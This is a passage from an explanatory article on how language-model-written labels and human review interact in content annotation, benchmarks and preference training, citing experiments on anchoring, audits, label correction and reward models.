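The team draws 300 of the unflagged comments and gets ten independent labels for each. On average, the sample contains six contested comments. If the team looks more closely at any comment with at least three objections, it can expect to find about four of the six, plus about one false alarm. It has about a 2% chance of finding no contested comments. At the crowdworker prices Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023, the 3,000 labels would cost about $270, compared with about $72,000 for ten labels on each of the 80,000 comments.

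The audit costs the same for ten million comments, because its precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the collection. But it doesn't identify the other 1,600 or so contested comments. The team has to look for a feature shared by the ones it found, such as a slang term or a topic, and then send all comments with that feature to people. If the team finds no shared feature, it still knows roughly how many contested comments its flags miss.

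The choice of auditors matters as much as the size of the sample. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to the targeted group, and 80% of its members would object to the coded insult, along with 10% of everyone else, for an overall rate of 17%. A random panel of ten people would produce three or more objections only about 23% of the time, while a panel of ten group members would almost always produce that many. A general audit can therefore find no problem even when most of a minority group would disagree, and the only remedy is to recruit auditors from that group.

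Comparing error rates between groups of items can show where human review is needed. Chen and colleagues broke down their model's errors on sexually suggestive content by the main language of each video. In the language group with the worst results, the model wrongly marked 13.2% of acceptable videos as violations, compared with 8.6% overall. Chen and colleagues want a broader audit before letting the system accept more labels automatically.

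### People who see the model's answer first

Flagging a contested item achieves little if the reviewer then copies the model's label. The most direct test of whether reviewers do this is an experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had written a codebook with 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or skepticism". Annotators could choose as many as applied. Five crowdworkers labelled each excerpt without help, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Other groups of five saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in one of three forms:

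- a list under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted in the form where the annotator makes the choice

Schroeder and colleagues repeated the first form with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and again with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston and a different codebook.

Annotators took longer with suggestions, averaging 78 or 79 seconds per excerpt with the two lists and 66 seconds with highlighted labels, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions. Some of the increase may come from an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community better. But they did no better on test questions with clear answers, which annotators failed 11.6% of the time across all conditions. Those questions were too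 easy to show whether annotators' understanding of the difficult excerpts had changed.

The labels themselves changed a great deal. The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

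Annotators found the suggestions about as helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. Highlighting raised unanimity the most. All five people in that group agreed with 38% of the suggested labels, compared with 8% when people worked unaided. A team that took unanimity as a sign of reliability would have seen this as an improvement, even though the five people were no longer independent of one another.

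Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 labels twice, once against the labels of people who had worked alone and once against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list.

| GPT-4's F1 score (0 to 1) | Against unaided labels | Against labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
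| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Llama's average rose just as much when annotators had seen its suggestions, from 0.44 to 0.79. The findings about the community changed too. Unaided annotators found only four excerpts in which people said they had based their decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions, annotators found 19, making it tied for second most common. A health department relying on that figure could have planned a different campaign.

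Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is a plausible explanation. Another is that the suggestions served as reminders, since someone considering 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies. Some of the 15 additional excerpts may really have been about data. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the excerpts have no independently known correct labels. In either case, the reviewed labels are no longer an independent test of the model.

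Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched the unaided human labels (F1 of 0.44). Two models can therefore agree on excerpts that people would have labelled differently, and flagging only the excerpts on which the models disagree would miss these.

### Reviewers and planted errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a related experiment in which every item had a known answer. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each figure was described as correct "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

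Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying a rule from the instructions. This is discouraging for contested labels, where the problem is nearly always how to apply a concept.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so the choice of reviewers affects the labels even on a factual task. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. When participants had to type in the correct figure each time they rejected one, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy did not fall. For a contested item, that extra work would still discourage people from recording a dissenting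 reading.

Beck and colleagues did not have a group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't measure how many errors the suggestions caused. They found that people accept many plainly wrong suggestions, which the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues could not establish. Both studies used crowdworkers. Experts, or members of the community under discussion, might stick more firmly to their own judgments.

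### Labelling before looking

The obvious remedy is to have people label an item before they see the model's label. The tutoring project offers some support for this. The same two experts contributed to the codebook in three ways, and the researchers compared how accurately the models labeled with each resulting codebook.

| Source of the codebook | Accuracy of the models' labels | Average time per expert |
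|---|---|---|
| Initial codebook | 53.4% | – |
| A model's revisions, unchecked | 53.1% | None |
| A model's revisions, edited by the experts | 52.0–53.7% | 53 minutes |
| The experts' answers to a model's questions | 55.2–60.5% | 179 minutes |
| The experts' own labels and reasons | 64.9% | 169 minutes |
| The experts' final codebook | 57.8% | – |

Checking the model's revisions added almost nothing. The best result came from experts who labelled difficult remarks without seeing any model's label. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the model's label, because the experts spent far less time checking revisions than labelling and always checked revisions first. They had also just finished six months of work on the project, about 300 hours each by their own estimates. A new expert might not have achieved as much in three hours.

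If people need to see the model's answer, for example because it may point out something they missed, they can see it after giving their own label. The human annotator in the study by Najera and colleagues worked in this order, and some of the revisions introduced readings that no model had offered. The project should keep both the first label and the revised one, because only the first is independent evidence of how people read the item.

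Knowing that every item in their queue is contested can also influence annotators' judgments. Mixing in the randomly chosen audit items would make the queue less predictable and let the same annotators do both the review and the audit.

One independent reviewer is still too few to record a disagreement. If 30% of people would object to a flagged comment, a single reviewer will usually accept it, and the dataset will show no objection. Five independent reviewers will produce at least one objection 83% of the time. The dataset should keep each reviewer's vote and leave out the model's. For the 20,000 flagged comments in the earlier example, one label each would cost about $1,800 at 2023 prices and five would cost about $9,000. Five labels for each of the 100,000 comments would cost $45,000, so flagging still saves most of the money. A team that can't afford five labels for every flagged comment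 would learn more about disagreement by having five people label a random fifth of the flagged comments than by having one person label them all.

### What to report

Readers of a study can't tell from the words "humans reviewed the labels" whether five people judged each item independently or one person clicked "accept". Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the codebook and report agreement among models, among people, or between the two, calculated on a random subset of the collection. The random subset matters because agreement will look too low if calculated only on flagged items and too high if calculated only on the rest.

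The experiments on reviewers suggest that a report should also state which items people labelled, how the project chose them, how many people judged each one, and whether they saw a model's answer first. If they did, their agreement is not evidence of reliability, nor is the same model's score against their labels evidence of its accuracy. Casanova and colleagues would also test several plausible definitions, since a confident model may be applying the wrong one.

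A low number of flags could mean that people agree about the collection or that the models all missed the same objections. To tell which, researchers need people to check a random sample of the unflagged items. A report of this audit needs to include how many unflagged items people checked, who the auditors were, and how often they disagreed with the models or with one another. Researchers who also record each item's chance of selection can use the same human labels to correct their totals statistically.

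## Training and testing AI systems on labels written by models

Developers use labels to train classifiers and chatbots and to score other models, so an interpretation missing from the labels could also be missing from the systems people use. The most direct comparison so far shows little sign of damage, since classifiers trained on model labels mostly scored higher than those trained on human labels.

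### Model labels and human labels on TikTok

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. A language model picked out the 25,974 comments that concerned immigration. The task was to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. In a pilot with a single yes-or-no question, ten people hardly agreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.175), so the researchers split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counts as "hostile" only if both answers are yes.

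Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments. The 3,800 training comments got one label each, and the 1,200 test comments got three to six each, whose majority vote was the gold label. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B answered the same two questions about all 25,974 immigration comments. Hakimi and colleagues then fine-tuned four small language models on each set of labels. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for "hostile" and "not hostile", out of 100.

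| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 74.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| About 24,700 from Qwen3.5 | $73 at cloud prices | 73.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

Three of the four classifiers performed better when trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels than when trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. For two of those three, the gain came entirely from having more labels, since training on 3,800 model labels worked no better than training on 3,800 human ones.

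The test may also penalise human labels for containing dissent. One crowdworker labelled 65% of the comments on welfare and economic competition as hostile, while the other five labelled 18% to 33% that way. This crowdworker supplied about a sixth of the human training labels, but two other people could outvote them on most test comments. Some of what the human-trained classifiers learned from this crowdworker would count as error. Hakimi and colleagues did not test how much this affected the scores.

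The classifiers also made different kinds of errors. Those trained on human labels averaged 2.13 false alarms per missed hostile comment, compared with 2.15 for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 3.23 for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Classifiers trained on either model's labels were more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. Confidence exceeded 90% on 11% to 30% of errors with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels.

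A model and human annotators can label similar shares of comments hostile but disagree about which ones are. Of the 38 comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 labelled 63% hostile and people labelled 66% hostile, but they gave the same label to only half. Two annotators labelling at random at those rates would agree about 54% of the time.

### What soft labels can reveal

Since majority votes hide disagreement, Hakimi and colleagues also scored the classifiers against soft labels, which keep the split. The simpler kind is

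q = (k + 1) / (N + 2)

where k of N annotators called the comment hostile. Four of six annotators found hostility in a comment saying that the party AfD "is against criminal Ukrainians", so its soft label is 5/8, or 0.625. A classifier that flags this comment gets 0.625 of a correct detection and 0.375 of a false alarm. Scored this way, GPT-5.2's labels still did better on the same three classifiers, by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

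A second kind of soft label, based on Dawid and Skene's method, gave a larger lead, of 2.4 to 5.7 points. The method counts disagreement with its estimated true label as error, so it can rate annotators who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable. The larger lead is therefore not evidence that the classifiers reflect minority views.

Soft labels show that the result doesn't depend on majority voting, but they are weaker evidence about minority readings because the score uses only the classifier's yes-or-no decision. A classifier that is 51% sure of its answer on the AfD comment scores the same as one that is 99% sure. The average also covers all the test comments, including the roughly two thirds on which annotators were unanimous.

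Soft labels also can't reflect the views of readers who weren't asked. The six annotators all lived in Germany, five were white, and nobody had screened them for political views. If three annotators all find a comment harmless, the formula still gives it a soft label of 0.2, so that 0.2 doesn't represent any reader's objection.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) comes closer to testing which individual perspectives survive when a model writes the labels. Llama 2 relabelled hate speech and offensiveness datasets using annotator personas. With human labels, a method that considered who labelled each text worked best on a dataset with low agreement. Methods that ignored the annotator did better with Llama 2's labels, which would fit with the personas carrying little individual perspective. Llama 2 is an old model, so newer ones may give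 different results. Human labels alone don't solve the problem either. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that systems built to predict individual annotators are better at predicting people with popular opinions, and that having more labels from a person did not reliably help.

### Benchmarks that models have labelled

Hakimi and colleagues kept a test set labeled by humans, so they could have found out if the model labels were bad. A developer who also uses models to label the test set loses that check.

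Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, built a benchmark of 97,696 posts from X about the 2024 US election. Six models labelled each post for conspiracy claims, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, and the published labels are majority votes of three models. Three crowdworkers also labelled each of 1,000 posts. For each category, the table shows the share of posts flagged by a majority of the crowdworkers that the models also flagged, averaged over different combinations of three models.

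| | Share found by models | Agreement between two crowdworkers (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 85% | 0.21 |
| Conspiracy | 81% | 0.43 |
| Hate speech | 64% | 0.32 |
| Sensationalism | 62% | 0.23 |
| Satire | 49% | 0.16 |

The high figure for speculation is less impressive because individual models applied that label to between 33% and 59% of all posts. The models missed about half of the posts that the crowd's majority labeled as satire.

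Suppose the majority of human annotators label 60 of 1,000 posts as satire, and the models find 30 of these but wrongly add 30 others. On a benchmark that uses the models' labels, a new system that matched the human majority perfectly would get an F1 score of 50 out of 100, while a system that copied the models, errors included, would get 100.

The crowdworkers hardly agreed with each other on satire, so their majority label is an unreliable standard, and some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible. The human labels also depend on who the annotators are. Those further to the political right applied the "hate speech" label somewhat more often, and only three of the 34 annotators were Republicans. Wang and colleagues showed that model and human labels differ, but they did not rank any systems by both sets of labels to see whether the order changed.

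Better evidence of favouritism comes from models that grade other models' answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares judges' grades with how similarly the judge and the graded model behave. The two had an average correlation of 0.84, and a significant link remained after controlling for accuracy. These judges graded answers directly, so the result doesn't measure the size of the effect on a benchmark with fixed labels. Human review doesn't always fix the problem, since Schroeder and colleagues found that a model scores higher when annotators have seen its suggestions.

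### Correcting human labels with a model

Some teams use models to find mistakes in datasets that people have already labelled. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* for four datasets on whether a text is consistent with its source. In one example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the text "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally mislabelled as inconsistent with it.

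Four models, each run with four prompts, relabelled 160 items from each of four datasets. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two experts judged the item without seeing either label. The experts found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels. But when the two labels conflicted, the original was right more often than the models' label in three of the four datasets.

Correcting the test labels changed the ranking of systems. GPT-4 rose from third to first, while a small fine-tuned model fell from second to eighth. Some of this shift comes from the procedure, because the experts checked only items on which the models disagreed with the original label, so any correction moved that label towards the models. On the summarisation dataset, the models matched 60.6% of the original labels and 77.5% of the corrected ones, and no expert decision could have lowered their score.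 Mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data.

Nahum and colleagues automatically removed or flipped training labels that the models were confident were wrong, which improved a fine-tuned model by up to 4%. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, over two thirds of the disputed labels were errors, but experts would have kept the rest.

That tradeoff may be worthwhile for factual consistency, but the same rule could remove minority judgments on contested comments. If the 1,000 comments that 30% of people find offensive each have one human label, about 300 will be labeled "offensive". A model that confidently answers "not offensive" nearly every time would flip almost all of those labels. The dataset would look cleaner, and a classifier trained on it would match majority labels better. This harm is inferred, since Nahum and colleagues did not try their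 method on such a task.

Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, designed a method for correcting labels in subjective tasks that is meant to preserve reasonable disagreement. They put a text and its human label among the worked examples in a prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. If the model gave a different label, even though it could have copied the human one, the method treated the human label as unreasonable and replaced it. The method should keep a human label that is plausible to the model, even if the model would have chosen a different one.

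The method kept individual annotators' labels at similar rates even when the annotators often disagreed, which suggests that it tolerates some variety. Six colleagues, all men aged 20 to 28, generally preferred the stronger models' replacements to the original labels. Systems trained on the corrected labels benefited very little. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for a small emotion classifier.

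| Labels | Reddit comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Corrected in training and test data | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Corrected in training data only | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| The model's own labels, made without the human ones | 42.7 | 61.3 |

Scores rose only when the researchers corrected the test labels as well, so even the small gain may reflect test labels that were easier to match. The TikTok result may not generalise, because replacing human labels outright seriously hurt performance on the emotion tasks in the last row, although the models were older.

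The method also had trouble with insults that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. It preserved labels less reliably when the labels assumed an LGBTQ writer than when they assumed an outsider. Chochlakis and colleagues therefore urge "immense caution" in sensitive settings. The result is direct evidence that correction can treat two legitimate readings unequally, though the test set had only 84 examples and the study did not involve a deployed system.

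### Preference labels and the views chatbots offer

To train a chatbot on choices between two answers, developers train a reward model on those choices to score answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first work to use a language model's choices took harmlessness preferences from a model and helpfulness preferences from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, reports that model preferences can match human ones for training on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost, but can also pass on the biases of the model that supplied them.

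Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. A common form of training maximises reward while penalising departures from the chatbot's original behaviour, with a weight β on the penalty. If the chatbot first gave A and B equally often, then at the optimum

share of A / share of B = e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

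Suppose 60% of people prefer response A on many similar prompts. A project could train on single human votes, on the majority votes of five people, or on the choices of a model that picks A 97% of the time.

| Source of labels | Labels for A | r_A − r_B | Chatbot gives A, β = 1 | Chatbot gives A, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single human votes | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% |
| Majority of five | 68% | 0.77 | 68% | 82% |
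| One model | 97% | 3.48 | 97% | 99.9% |

Uniform labels nearly eliminate answer B. But with the smaller β, even accurately recorded human votes make B rarer than people's preferences would justify, so narrow answers can have causes other than model labels.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with human labels. Their reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed about a pair of answers as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores were better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. Models used as judges also picked clear winners when people disagreed, and tended to mark down chatbots for refusing unsafe requests or asking what the user meant.

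*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested six reward models and four model judges on answers to open-ended prompts, using 25 human ratings for each answer. The models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating for answers that people disagreed about or rated about equally. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any judge's correlation with human ratings falls when the answers hardly differ in quality.

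Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Value Drifts* that other training data do more than such scores to narrow the views a chatbot expresses. They tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change in stance came when the models learned to imitate example answers. Training on conversations with GPT-3.5 raised one model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training.

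Preference training on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4, changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues say this is because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair usually expressed similar values. Some of the changes were too large to call minimal, as they do. On climate change, one algorithm raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points, while another raised it by one point and the share of opposing answers by ten. The same labels can therefore push a chatbot in different directions depending on the algorithm.

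The broader claim that chatbots give near-identical answers is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. They found a river metaphor in 80.5% of 750 answers, along with many rarer metaphors. They don't deny that the answers are concentrated, but point out that nobody had measured how varied people's answers would be. Changing the prompt also made the models' answers more varied.

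Human preference data can be narrow too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a volunteer project with over 13,000 contributors, who had a median age of 26 and were 89% men. The answers shown to annotators matter as much as who the annotators are, because nobody can choose a view that neither answer expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that prompting one model for different answers gave people a better choice than sampling from 21 models in the usual way.

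These studies show that reward models and model judges handle contested preferences badly, but none tested whether model-written preferences narrow chatbots' views, so that remains an inference. To test it, researchers would have to train two copies of a chatbot on the same answer pairs, one with human choices and one with a model's, and compare the range of views they express. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It shows that using a small set of human preferences to correct a model's works better than mixing the two. But if the human set contains one vote per pair from a narrow pool, the correction will only move the chatbot towards that pool's views.

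### From a border comment to a removal

One comment in the TikTok data illustrates part of how losing a possible reading could affect a moderation decision. The comment, "Diese Grenze war vorher auch geschützt" ("This border was protected before too"), can be taken as a remark about policy, with no hostility towards immigrants. GPT-5.2 called it hostile when asked a single question, and asking two questions did not solve the problem for border comments in general.

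| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model labels border comments hostile | Measured: GPT-5.2 did so for 82% of 51 comments, people for 33% |
| A classifier learns the pattern | Measured on about 11 test comments: their share of false alarms was 5.1 times their share of the test set, against 2.4 times with human labels |
| The classifier is confident in the mistake | Measured for all errors together, not for border comments alone |
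| The comment skips human review because confidence is high | Not measured |
| The platform removes the comment, and an appeal fails or never comes | Not measured |
| People stop posting similar criticism | Not measured |

The developer would not notice the problem from the overall score, because removing the border comments from the test set changed it by at most 0.4 points. A human-labeled sample could correct an estimate of how much hostility the platform contains, but it would not change the label on this comment.

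The researchers could detect the problem in this case because the model overrode the reading that most of the annotators shared. It would be harder to detect if the model overrode a minority reading. If only the strict crowdworker saw hostility in a comment about welfare, the majority label would be "not hostile", and a classifier that confidently agreed would be marked correct. The comment would stay up, so there would be no removal for the platform to review or the writer to appeal. The platform would learn of the minority reading only if someone who found the comment hostile reported it.
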